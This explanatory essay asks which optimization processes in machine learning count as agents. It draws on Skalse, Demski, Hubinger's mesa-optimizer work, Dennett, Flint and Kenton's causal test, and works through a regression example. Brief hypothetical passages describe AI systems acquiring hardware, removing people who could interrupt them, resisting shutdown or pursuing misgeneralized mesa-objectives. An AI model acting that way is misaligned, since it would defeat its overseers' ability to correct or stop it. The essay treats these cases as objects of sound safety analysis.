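# Which optimization processes in machine learning count as agents

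## What counts as an optimizer and what counts as an agent

An optimization process is any procedure whose result scores well on some measure because of how the procedure works. Machine learning, which fits programs to data instead of having people write every rule by hand, uses many such processes. An agent, loosely, is something that acts to achieve a goal. The two ideas overlap. A chess program optimizes and appears to act for a goal, but few people would call the formula that fits a straight line to a set of points an agent, even though it also optimizes. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, disagree about which optimizers count as agents. They care because a system with its own goals may have goals nobody intended.

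### The optimizers in one training run

Even a modest experiment can contain several optimization processes. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained a small language model for five minutes at a time. The model is a mathematical function with about 50 million adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next piece. Training is meant to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly those probabilities fit the text that really came next. After each batch of text, an update rule changes the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. This is called gradient descent, and the experiment used two refinements of it together, Muon and AdamW.

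Gradient descent does not choose settings such as the number of layers in the model or the size of each step. Engineers call these settings hyperparameters, and here there were 14. An outer loop chose them by repeatedly proposing settings, training the model for five minutes, and scoring it on text held back from training. The loop ran for 24 hours. The score was in bits per byte, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each byte of new text using the model's predictions, so lower is better.

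In some runs, a classical algorithm ran the outer loop. One such algorithm, CMA-ES, keeps a bell-shaped distribution over possible settings and moves it towards those that have scored well. In other runs, a large language model (LLM) read the results of earlier trials, then proposed settings or rewrote the training code. The classical algorithm TPE lowered the score from about 0.991 to 0.9768 on average, and the LLM Claude Opus 4.6, editing code, lowered it to 0.9770. People readily call an LLM in this role an agent but rarely call TPE one, though the two did the same job about equally well. The best score, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which CMA-ES passed its internal state to Opus 4.6 on 30% of trials and kept learning from every result.

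The training process consists of the data, loss, update rule and outer loop. It produces a policy, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expresses a policy as the probability of each action given the current state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. A policy is frozen once its parameters no longer change.

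A neural network can, in a sense, keep learning after its parameters are fixed. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely, shaped the network until its own activity carried out a learning algorithm, and that algorithm can keep learning without parameter updates. The computation inside a network is therefore another candidate for the optimizer, along with the update rule, the outer loop and the policy as a whole.

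### Solving a problem and changing the world

Much confusion about these candidates comes from the word "optimizer". *Two senses of “optimizer”* (Skalse, 2019) separates two meanings. In the first sense, an optimizer solves a formally stated optimization problem. Skalse's examples include gradient descent and a linear program solver, which finds the largest value of some quantity under linear constraints. In the second, an optimizer pushes its surroundings in a particular direction, as people do, and as a reinforcement learning system does within its environment.

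Skalse argued that a system can be an optimizer or an agent without being both. A linear program solver is an optimizer, but if it were connected to the controls of a simulated world, its outputs would not steer that world toward any particular outcome unless someone designed the connection cleverly. A simple reinforcement learner that keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each situation learns to steer its environment reliably, yet on Skalse's account it runs no optimization algorithm inside. This second example is debatable, since picking the largest entry in a row of the table is a very short search. The solver is the clearer example, and the one relevant to the view Skalse was criticizing.

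Skalse was criticizing a passage in *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom imagined that software built only to find answers might hit on a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and removing the people who could interrupt it. Skalse objected that the passage gives no reason why making a solver more powerful would turn it into a system with goals for the outside world. Evan Hubinger, who has co-authored related work with Skalse, accepted in the comments that a solver will not generally rewrite itself in this way. But he pointed to a common way for training to make the change. Gradient descent could produce a mere solver early on, then adjust the same network into something that acts on its environment.

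Another commenter rejected the distinction outright, arguing that every algorithm runs on a physical computer. The computer reaches its answer by rearranging matter, so every solver already optimizes its environment. On this view, engineering keeps the solver within a narrow part of that environment, and the engineering may fail.

Skalse had anticipated this by comparing two computers. One solves very large linear programs very quickly, while the other solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from switching it off. Both are physical, and the first may well be the better solver, so neither being physical nor being powerful explains the difference. Another reply in the thread explained that any computer changes its surroundings by running, but an optimizer in the second sense must systematically bring about some particular state of them.

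The objection still has some force for special designs. One commenter described a solver that searches through possible programs, predicts which would give the answer soonest, and runs that one. A candidate program might finish sooner by emitting radio signals to reach the internet through a nearby router and order extra hardware, so the search would favour it. The commenter suggested having the search optimize a fixed formula for estimating speed, of the kind used in complexity theory, instead of speed itself. Whether the system remains only a solver therefore depends a good deal on what its search optimizes, and Skalse agreed that one has to examine such leaks case by case.

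### Selection and control

Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) draws a related but different distinction. It starts from the idea that one can measure optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities, then distinguishes processes by the kind of space involved. A selection process can construct any candidate in the space, evaluate it and discard it, and only the final output matters. A control process can follow only one path, and each decision changes what it can do next. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which steers by its sensors and cannot undo a turn.

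This makes control harder to measure than selection. One can judge a selection process by comparing its output with a candidate drawn at random. The missile's alternatives never happened, so anyone measuring its success has to decide what else it might have done, and perhaps also infer what its target was.

A thermostat is a simple controller with a sensor, a switch and a rule for correcting the temperature when it drifts. Real thermostats store a target temperature, but Demski observes that a similar device could work without any one part that represents its target. A guided missile can add a simple model of the world to track what it is chasing. It probably still computes its course from fixed formulas, though Demski was unsure about actual missiles. A chess program is also a controller, because every move in a real game counts, but it chooses each move by selection, trying many continuations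 on an internal board before playing. Demski considers the chess program clearly agent-like and suspects that agent-like behaviour begins in simpler systems.

Control can also be nested inside selection. Gradient descent in a physics simulator can select a network that then controls a robot. A good search can itself contain something like control, since each evaluation takes effort that can't be recovered. The outer loop in the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues selects among settings, but at five minutes a trial most methods got only a few hundred attempts, so it mattered which settings they tried next. Demski considered defining selection as optimization where only the end result counts and control as optimization where each step counts as it happens. Evolution doesn't fit this definition, because it is plainly selection but acts on living populations throughout. Demski came to think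 that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more than two classes of system.

### Optimizers inside trained models

Demski was responding to a definition of an optimizer that covers only selection. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. What the system achieves doesn't matter. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything; the person who designed it did the searching.

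By this standard, gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and they call the measure it optimizes the base objective. Sometimes the model it finds also runs a search, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. Such a model is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion in its search is the mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole trained network, not a smaller agent inside it. Programmers write down the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good results in training.

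On Demski's reading, the definition is so strict that it excludes the guided missile, even though the missile has a model of the world, and it could exclude much more powerful controllers. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that worry them.

In the comments on Skalse's post, Hubinger proposed defining an agent as an optimizer that searches over what its own action should be. A chess program that compares its own possible moves qualifies, but a linear program solver does not obviously qualify, because it searches over values of variables. Another commenter wondered whether this definition made agents merely a subclass of solvers, in which case it might include programs that do well on a formal problem but do nothing else of interest. Hubinger preferred it because he generally found definitions based on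 mechanism more useful than those based on behaviour.

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) instead requires an agent to have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, keep an updated representation of the environment's state, and pursue goals through multi-step planning, "not just optimization". A chatbot that treats each input separately is not an agent by this definition, however much optimization went into making it.

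### The intentional stance and three tests

The behavioural definitions draw on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The first is to work from its physical make-up. The second is to assume that it will function as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. The third, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. People predict one another this way, and it also works on chess computers. One could treat a lectern as an agent that wants to stay where it is, but Dennett argues that this yields no prediction that anyone lacked before. On this view, people are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it then predicts is an objective fact.

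Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such success settles what a system's goal is. Behaviour that fits the goal of winning a tennis match may fit the goal of winning it by a certain margin equally well. They raise related doubts about inferring goals from a model's internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Dennett could accept part of this, since he allows that two rival interpretations may sometimes predict equally well. The system's particular goal would then be uncertain, but it would still be a fact about the system that assuming it has some goal is useful.

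Three tests of agency recur in this literature.

- The behavioural test looks only at what a system does. A system passes to the degree that some goal explains its behaviour better than a direct description of how it responds to its inputs.
- The mechanistic test looks inside a system for parts such as search, a model of the world or a represented goal. A system without such parts fails, however purposeful it looks from outside.
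- The counterfactual test asks whether a system's policy would change if its actions affected the world differently. A system that would carry on as before, even with every chance to learn of the change, fails.

The behavioural test and the definition of Hubinger and colleagues can classify even very simple systems differently. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the behavioural test into a calculation. It treats the thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the target" are about equally simple descriptions. The policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is a much clearer case of an agent on this test, even when it plays without explicit look-ahead search. A full description of the network is a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. Someone applying the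 definition of Hubinger and colleagues would still have to find out whether the network carries out a search internally.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed the counterfactual test in *Discovering Agents* and gave it a formal causal definition. They object that judging by actual behaviour alone can confuse luck with purpose. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. An existing thermostat fails the test because it would not adjust if somebody altered the heater to cool the room.

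### Why the label matters

Kenton and colleagues want to identify agents because a system that competently pursues a goal may keep pursuing it in situations its designers didn't foresee, and may gather resources or resist shutdown along the way. In this literature, calling something an agent therefore implies that it could pursue an unwanted goal. This particular concern applies less to a process that only optimizes.

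The list can have more than one entry for a single training run. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The base objective rewards reaching a door, but a policy that seeks out red things would score just as well throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, that policy may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door. Someone who inspected only the loss, or only the update rule, would not see the problem. Watching the policy may not be enough either. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with an unwanted goal could behave well for as long as good behaviour served that goal, and that a system that fails at a task may lack the ability rather than have a different goal.

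Some proposals already tie practical consequences to whether a system counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for agency, reports a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that draws on American case law about intent. On the scale for purpose, a system with no represented goal that only reacts scores 0, and one that sustains self-directed agency across different contexts scores 4. The resulting levels are thresholds for how strictly to manage a system's risks.

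## One regression solved by a formula and by gradient descent

The disagreement over which optimizers are agents is easier to follow on a problem small enough to work by hand. One such problem is fitting a line through the origin, y = wx, to two data points, (1, 2) and (2, 3). No such line passes through both, since (1, 2) requires w = 2 and (2, 3) requires w = 1.5. The usual definition of the best fit is the w that minimizes the sum of the squared errors, (w − 2)² + (2w − 3)².

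A closed-form estimator is a formula that gives the best-fitting parameters in one calculation. For this w, the formula multiplies each x by its y, adds the products, and divides by the sum of the squared x values, which gives (2 + 6)/(1 + 4) = 8/5, or 1.6.

Gradient descent approaches the best w, 1.6, gradually. Halving the squared error first simplifies the arithmetic without changing the best w, and makes the slope of the loss 5w − 8. With a step size of 0.1, the program subtracts 0.1 times the slope from w at each step. Starting at w = 0, the slope is −8, so w moves to 0.8. The slope there is −4, which moves w to 1.2, and the next two steps bring it to 1.4 and 1.5. Each step halves the remaining distance to 1.6, and after ten steps w is within 0.002 of it.

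We cannot tell the two methods apart by their answers alone. Both give 1.6, and changing the second point to (2, 4) makes both give 2. If gradient descent is closer to being an agent than the formula is, it must be because of how it works or what it would do under some other change.

### Changing the loss

One such change is to add up the sizes of the errors instead of their squares, so that the loss is |w − 2| + |2w − 3|. The best w is now 1.5, where the total error is 0.5, but the formula still returns 1.6, where it is 0.6. A descent program that lets the user supply the loss needs no other change. Below 1.5 the new slope is −3, so from 0 the program moves 0.3 at a time and reaches 1.5 on the fifth step. With a fixed step size it then keeps jumping around near 1.5, because the slope doesn't shrink as w gets closer. Programmers usually handle this by shrinking the steps.

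The descent program is retargetable, meaning that someone can make it optimize a different objective by changing only the part that states the objective. The formula has no such part because it comes from setting the slope of the squared error to zero and solving for w, so a different objective requires a new derivation.

Retargetability depends more on how the program is written than on whether it uses gradient descent. If a programmer typed in the slope as 5w − 8, the descent program could only fit these two points by squared error. A solver that accepts any smooth loss, works out its slope symbolically and solves for where the slope is zero would be retargetable over a wide range of losses without using gradient descent. It would fail on the absolute error, though, because that slope jumps from −3 to 1 at w = 1.5 and is never zero.

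The property also comes in degrees. Suppose the formula accepts a weight, a, that sets how much the second point counts. The formula becomes (2 + 6a)/(1 + 4a), which equals 1.6 when a is 1 and approaches 1.5 as a grows. The user can now choose among many objectives, but all of them are weighted squared errors.

A person could respond to the new loss by switching to a new formula. Each data point implies its own value of w, and the new formula takes the median of those values, weighted by x, which gives 1.5. So a statistician who knows many formulas, together with those formulas, is a retargetable system. But if we count the statistician as part of the system, almost any tool becomes retargetable, and the property no longer distinguishes one tool from another.

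It makes more sense to treat the person as outside the system in both cases and ask how much of the problem they still have to solve. If the objective changes, someone using the descent program only has to state the new one and the computer finds the new w, while someone using the formula must solve the new problem themselves or find someone who already has. Hubinger and colleagues reasoned similarly about the bottle cap, where the designer did the searching.

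Changing the loss resembles the counterfactual test because it changes the consequences of each choice of w. The formal version of that test, however, needs a causal model of the whole set-up. Retargetability alone is a weak sign of agency, because a sorting routine that accepts any ordering rule is also retargetable, and few people would call it an agent.

### What a step of descent leaves out

Gradient descent has no model of what its steps will do. At w = 0 the halved squared error is 6.5 and the slope is −8. Extending that slope in a straight line gives a predicted drop in loss of 6.4 for a step of 0.8, but the actual drop is 4.8 because the slope flattens along the way. The program doesn't make this prediction or check it afterwards.

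With a larger step size of 0.5, the same rule moves w from 0 to 4, where the loss is 14.5, more than twice its starting value. It then moves w to −2 and then to 7, further from 1.6 each time. Plain descent does not forecast the next loss, though even a crude forecast would be enough to stop this.

Plain gradient descent also has no pool of candidates. It holds one value of w and replaces it without ever comparing it with another. A program that tried the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 for w and kept the best would be a clear case of what Demski calls selection. Some versions of gradient descent do try several step lengths and keep the one with the lowest loss, so a programmer can add a small amount of selection without changing much else.

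Gradient descent also lacks foresight, since each step depends only on the slope at the current w. That does no harm here because the loss has a single valley. On a loss with two valleys, small steps lead to the bottom of whichever valley the run started in, even if the other is much deeper.

Hubinger and colleagues still count gradient descent as a search, so a search in their sense doesn't have to compare candidates or predict anything. The chess program in Demski's essay does both, which is why it looks like an agent.

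### Learning rules as policies

An account of why gradient descent takes the steps it does can still involve foresight. Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, treat an update rule as a policy for crossing a landscape whose height at each setting of the parameters is the loss. The policy's observations are information about the landscape, such as the local slope, and its actions are changes to the parameters. They find that many familiar update rules are the best policies under particular assumptions.

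The derivation begins with a single step, d, chosen to minimize d²/(2η) plus an estimate of the loss after the step, where η is the step size. The term d²/(2η) penalizes large moves because the estimate is only reliable nearby. If the estimate extends the current slope in a straight line, the best d is −η times the slope. For the regression at w = 0, this is again 0.8.

If the estimate also includes the curvature of the loss, which is 5 here, the best step becomes 8/(10 + 5), or about 0.53. As η grows, the penalty disappears and the step approaches 8/5. This limit is Newton's method, which fits a parabola to the loss and moves to its minimum. The loss in this regression is exactly a parabola, so Newton's method goes from 0 to 1.6 in one step, using the same division as the formula. On other losses it has to repeat the process, but it usually needs fewer steps than gradient descent. Quanta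 Magazine's *Three Hundred Years Later, a Tool from Isaac Newton Gets an Update* (2025) describes its convergence as quadratic and that of gradient descent as linear. The steady halving of the error in this regression is linear convergence.

The derivation makes the two methods look more alike than they did at first. Each step of plain gradient descent is the closed-form solution to an easier problem, which replaces the loss with a straight-line approximation and penalizes large moves. The formula doesn't need these intermediate problems because the squared error of a straight-line model is simple enough to minimize directly.

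Vastola and colleagues then score whole paths through the landscape. They penalize a path at each moment for moving fast and for being where the loss is high. A penalty t units of time ahead is multiplied by e^(−γt), where γ is the discount rate. When γ is large, almost only the immediate future matters, and the best path follows the slope downhill, as plain gradient descent does. In this sense, plain gradient descent is short-sighted, or "myopic".

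With a smaller γ, the best path depends on how fast the parameters are already moving as well as on the slope. This is momentum, which engineers had long added to descent because it worked. When γ is zero, the result is what Vastola and colleagues call the ballistic rule, which divides the slope by the square root of the curvature. A direction with four times the curvature converges four times as fast under plain descent but only twice as fast under the ballistic rule, so the flatter directions lag less. The researchers tried a version of this rule on two small image-recognition networks, where it generally did better than plain descent and either roughly matched or did worse than Adam, the popular update rule on which AdamW is based.

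When a loss has two valleys, optimizing over a longer horizon can reach the deeper one. Gradient descent settled in the shallower valley, where it started. The best long-run path climbed out of that valley and crossed to the deeper one, so its loss rose before it fell.

In real training, nobody can plan such a path in advance, because nobody knows the whole landscape. Each update usually relies on a small batch of data, and the training loss only approximates the loss on new data. Vastola and colleagues model this partial observability with a learner that uses Bayesian inference to update its estimates of the slope and curvature as it observes new slopes. They assume that the estimates shrink towards zero and grow less certain without new observations, and that observed slopes scatter more where the curvature is greater. After several approximations, the best update rule divides the estimated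 slope by the square root of its estimated scatter, which is nearly what Adam does.

Other assumptions give rules that differ more from plain descent. Measuring distances between parameter settings differently gives natural gradient descent. If an outside influence keeps pushing the parameters, the best path may spiral or settle somewhere other than the lowest point. Some of these rules can't be written as plain descent on any loss, with or without momentum.

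None of this means the training code plans ahead. In the example with two valleys, the researchers used the entire loss function to find the path with the lowest total cost. A program that uses momentum just carries part of its last step into the next one. It doesn't represent the future, even if a far-sighted planner would have chosen the same rule. Vastola and colleagues offer the framework to explain why features such as momentum help. They note that it ignores how much memory and computation an optimizer uses, and they leave open how to match its assumptions to particular cases.

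The result is also weak evidence of agency because the framework is so flexible. A researcher who can vary the discount rate, the geometry, the outside influences and the learner's beliefs can make many different rules come out as optimal. The description may then predict nothing new, as with Dennett's lectern. The navigation account does better where it suggests new rules to try, such as the ballistic one, but the credit for that goes to the researchers' planning.

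### Disturbing a run

Disturbing the methods while they run is another way to compare them. Researchers have not settled on a general definition of optimization, and *Defining optimization*, a research group's page, lists finding one among the group's core problems. Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) proposes a definition based on recovery from disturbance. Under this definition, an optimizing system tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way.

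Flint's main computational example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone uses a debugger to overwrite the current estimate while the program runs, the next steps move the new value back towards the answer. Most programs altered in this way would crash, ignore the change or give a wrong result. From −1, however, the printed program settles on minus the square root of two, and from 100 its steps grow without limit, so Flint's claim that any starting number works is too strong.

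The regression recovers more reliably. Suppose someone overwrites w with 10 after the third step. With a step size of 0.1, the next values are 5.8 and 3.7, and the error keeps halving until w is back at 1.6. w returns to 1.6 from any starting value. But changing the step size to 0.5 makes w diverge, and scrambling the code may stop the run altogether.

The formula has no such tendency. If someone changes the 8 in the numerator to 10 before the division, the formula returns 2, and nothing later corrects the error. By Flint's definition, the descent run is an optimizing system and a single use of the formula is not.

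Much of that difference comes from repetition. If the formula runs in a loop that recalculates w from the data every second, it too will undo any change to w, faster than descent would. Whether a system meets the definition therefore depends as much on the loop around a calculation as on the calculation itself. Commenters on the essay raised a related objection, that some procedures plainly optimize without improving anything over time, such as a solver that uses algebra to find where the slope is zero. This is a serious gap for someone who thinks optimization is about the quality of the result, but it may not matter to someone who wants to know which systems will resist interference.

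Flint looks at the whole physical computer, including the memory that holds w, and does not assume that every system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it optimizes. A robot and the vase it is moving fit this division fairly well. A tree grows towards its full size even after someone cuts off a branch, but no particular part of it does the optimizing. Flint also asks how easily a microscopic change could redirect a system. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no such change will make a ball in a valley come to rest in a different place.

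On some of these measures, the descent run resembles the robot. It has an identifiable engine, the code, and changing a few bits in the stored data or loss will redirect it. But its ability to overcome disturbances is closer to the ball's. Flint imagines a barrier that a capable robot would lift the ball over, but that would stop a ball rolling by itself. A bump in the loss stops plain descent in much the same way.

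Flint treats goal-directed agents as a smaller class within the optimizing systems, so a system can pass this test without being an agent, as the tree does. In a review published with the essay, a reader proposed that an agent must also be able to learn, meaning that it can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which world it is in. The reviewer argued that without this requirement, concern about dangerous optimization would have to cover bacteria and runaway global warming as well as AI, though the three call for very different remedies.

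Gradient descent meets the reviewer's requirement to a limited extent. The same code can fit many data sets that its programmer never saw, because it recomputes the slope of the loss at each step. But it retains only the value of w between steps, and that number is also the only thing it acts on.

Flint would not expect a clear verdict anyway. A person needs a liver to earn money, but on Flint's account, asking whether the liver is the part that optimizes for money makes no more sense than asking which part of a planet and its star does the orbiting. Similarly, a statistician, the formula they choose and the computer may well form a system that optimizes for low error, but that doesn't establish that the formula is an optimizer.

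### Whether descent is a kind of selection

If gradient descent doesn't plan, one could group it with evolution. *Optimisation* (2026), an essay that prompted a dispute on this point, distinguishes two ways something can become good at achieving an outcome. Predictions about how to achieve the outcome may guide its behaviour, as when a program searches a tree of moves in Connect Four. Or some process may have selected behaviour that achieves the outcome, as when bacteria develop resistance to antibiotics. The essay lists gradient descent on Atari games as selective and treats AlphaZero, which trains its policy on games it plays against itself, as a mixture of the two.

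The distinction is meant to keep people from mistaking selected behaviour for planned behaviour. People who make this mistake may expect the behaviour to work in new situations, assume that somebody intended it, or overlook how much optimization produced it because they see no computation.

One commenter doubted that gradient descent is a selection process. They argued that selection requires a varied population from which some members are removed, leaving survivors with more of some quality, whereas gradient descent has no population and rejects nothing. The commenter suspected that this difference could matter in practice, citing work in which training a language model with an evolutionary method had different effects from training it with gradient descent.

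Several people defended the comparison between natural selection and gradient descent. One argued that both work locally, with little or no foresight, across an enormous space of designs, and that descent could count as choosing among all the small steps available from its current point. Another pointed out that some mathematical models of evolution are gradient flows, a continuous version of gradient descent. A third suggested that training strengthens useful circuits already present in a network's random starting parameters, which would provide the missing variation, but someone replied that, as far as they knew, this was false.

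The regression has one parameter and no circuits, so it cannot involve selection among circuits. Choosing among possible steps does have an exact meaning here, since the step of 0.8 minimizes the penalized straight-line estimate that Vastola and colleagues write down. But the program only multiplies the slope by −0.1 and never generates an alternative step to reject. Descent is therefore local and lacks foresight, as selection does, but it has no variation to work on.

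The essay's warning about new situations doesn't depend on settling that question. Both original data points lie on the line y = x + 1, which gives 11 at x = 10, while the fitted line, y = 1.6x, gives 16. If y = x + 1 is the true relationship, the fitted line is badly wrong outside the data, and equally wrong whether gradient descent or the formula produced the 1.6. The error comes from the data and the choice of a line through the origin, so describing the optimizer would not have revealed it.

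Prediction and selection can also produce each other. The commenters noted that selection may favour things that predict, as evolution did with animals, and that this is the central idea in the work of Hubinger and colleagues on mesa-optimizers. A programmer may also run a genetic algorithm because they predict it will find a good design. Similarly, the person who sets up the regression predicts that gradient descent will reach a good w, although nothing in the descent program makes that prediction.

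### The process and its products

People also describe evolution as if it chose things. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes treating natural selection itself as an agent from treating its products as agents, according to Robert Wilson's review of the book. Biologists treat a product as an agent when, for instance, they say that a cactus has the goal of surviving and that its spines are a strategy against animals that would eat it. Okasha defends treating products as agents, within limits, but rejects treating the process as one.

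The main limit is what Okasha calls unity of purpose. An organism is agent-like to the extent that its traits evolved because they all contributed to one goal, its fitness (roughly, its success in leaving descendants). In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria, small structures inside the cells, make the plant male-sterile. Male sterility helps those genes spread but makes no sense as a goal of the plant. Wilson objects that few organisms have complete unity of purpose, and people don't either, so the condition is probably a matter of degree.

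Okasha objects on practical grounds to describing natural selection as an agent, because doing so encourages people to picture selection as directed towards ever-higher fitness and perfectly adapted organisms (Veit 2021, *Agential thinking*). Okasha examined the mathematical arguments that selection maximizes fitness and concluded that they don't establish this in general. Veit notes that Dennett often speaks of mother nature as an agent. In a review of Okasha's book, Veit (2021, *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*) agrees that such talk probably does more harm than good, but allows that it can help learners and mentions a defence of it by the philosopher Hannah Rubin.

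Training likewise has two candidates for agent: the process that adjusts the parameters and the model it produces. The parallel is most useful for showing that a product's goals, if it has any, need not match what the process favours. Evolution favoured a taste for rich food that now damages people's health, and the maze policy that seeks red things instead of doors would be a similar case. Saying that gradient descent "wants" a low loss encourages people to assume that the trained model wants the same.

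Okasha's own objection applies less well to gradient descent. Nothing guarantees that natural selection will raise fitness, but in the regression any step size between 0 and 0.4 brings w closer to 1.6 at every step until it gets there, so it is not a mistake to picture the process as directed towards lower loss. The guarantee weakens in large neural networks, where the loss has many valleys and each update uses only a batch of data, but even there somebody wrote down the loss in advance and designed the updates to reduce it. Natural selection has no stated objective that anyone could edit, so it can't be retargeted the way a descent program can. Breeding is a closer match because a breeder can decide to favour a different trait.

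Unity of purpose also works differently in training. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter to reduce the same loss, and a network has no obvious equivalent of the mitochondrial genes that spread at the plant's expense. But a shared loss guarantees only that the parts contributed to low loss on the training data, so a trained network need not be more unified than an organism. Many separate habits could produce low loss without together pursuing a single goal.

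The regression produces the number 1.6. This number has no traits that could serve a purpose and no behaviour that could adapt to an obstacle, so treating it as an agent would explain nothing. Gradient descent moves toward lower error but has no model of where it will end up. The same kind of descent can also produce a policy that acts on its surroundings, and that policy may be a much better candidate for agency than the descent that produced it.

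## A reinforcement-learning run and the frozen policy it produces

Kenton and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. By this counterfactual test, a reinforcement-learning run usually counts as an agent because it tends to adapt in this way. The frozen policy it produces usually does not count as one, although it seems the more natural candidate because it acts on its surroundings.

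### A mouse on ice

The paper's simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses to step left or right, but the floor is icy, so the mouse has probability p = 0.75 of landing on the side it chose and otherwise lands on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise.

A mouse that goes right finds the cheese if it lands on the right and the cheese is there (probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or if it slips to the left and the cheese is there (probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025), for a total probability of 0.70. A mouse that goes left finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese should go right.

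If q falls to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. The same happens if q stays at 0.9 but p falls to 0.25, because the mouse then usually lands on the side it didn't choose. If both change, the reversals cancel and right is better again. In general, going right beats going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.4 at the original settings.

A smaller change may not alter the mouse's choice. With q at 0.6, going right is still better, 0.55 to 0.45, so an experimenter who tried only that change might mistake the mouse for a toy that always goes right. The formal test therefore checks whether any change alters the policy.

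The example also illustrates one of Kenton and colleagues' objections to the behavioural test of Orseau and colleagues, which checks whether a goal gives a shorter description of behaviour. The mouse has so few possible behaviours that its whole policy can be described as "go right", and "it wants cheese" is no shorter.

### Variables and the rules behind them

The causal model of this example has three main variables: the mouse's choice, its position after the step, and whether it gets the cheese. The choice affects the position, which affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues call these object-level variables. Each one also has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on the variables that directly affect it. The mechanism for the position is the slip probability, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the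 choice is the mouse's policy.

In a series of trials, an experimenter can change an object-level variable by, for example, pushing the mouse to the left in a single trial after it has finished learning, so the mouse has no chance to adapt. To change a mechanism, the experimenter alters the ice or where the cheese is placed in every trial, so that the mouse can learn about the change.

Causal models usually assume that mechanisms don't respond to one another. For example, the physical law that relates altitude to temperature is the same in a flat country and a mountainous one. The mouse breaks this assumption, because moving the cheese changes the mouse's policy. The mouse finds out about the move from earlier trials or in some other way, which is how the cheese can influence a choice that comes before it.

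### How the algorithms find decisions and utilities

The first algorithm looks for links of this kind by holding all but two variables fixed, changing one of the two and checking whether the other changes. Doing this for every pair gives a graph whose edges show the direct influences among the object-level variables and the mechanisms.

The graph alone doesn't reveal what the mouse is after. Its policy responds to the ice as well as to the cheese, though it has no interest in the ice for its own sake. To separate the two, the algorithm cuts some of the connections and looks again. It calls an edge from one mechanism to another terminal if the edge meets two conditions:

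- The response continues even when the variable governed by the first mechanism no longer affects anything further along.
- The response stops when the variable governed by the responding mechanism no longer affects anything further along.

The edge from the cheese mechanism to the policy meets both conditions. The first requires no cuts, because getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model. The second is met because, if the ice carried the mouse to a random side whatever it chose, the mouse would have no reason to care where the cheese is, and its policy would stop responding to the cheese mechanism.

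The edge from the ice to the policy does not meet the first condition, because the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice if its chance of getting cheese no longer depends on its position.

A second algorithm turns the labelled graph into a description of a game. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism. It is a utility, something an agent pursues for its own sake, if a terminal edge leads out of its mechanism. So the mouse's choice is a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and the position is neither. Decisions and utilities joined by terminal edges belong to the same agent, so the algorithm can count the agents in a system such as an actor-critic learner. If no mechanism responds to another, as when one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the algorithm finds no agents.

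### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the right game if the system really is a game between agents and satisfies five assumptions:

- Each agent has at least one decision that can affect one of its own utilities, and no chain of such links joins different agents.
- After any change to the mechanisms, every agent plays its best response to the others in every situation.
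- When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal edges leading into them.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The first assumption excludes some realistic cases. For example, if a robot and the person it assists share a single utility, the second algorithm merges them into one agent.

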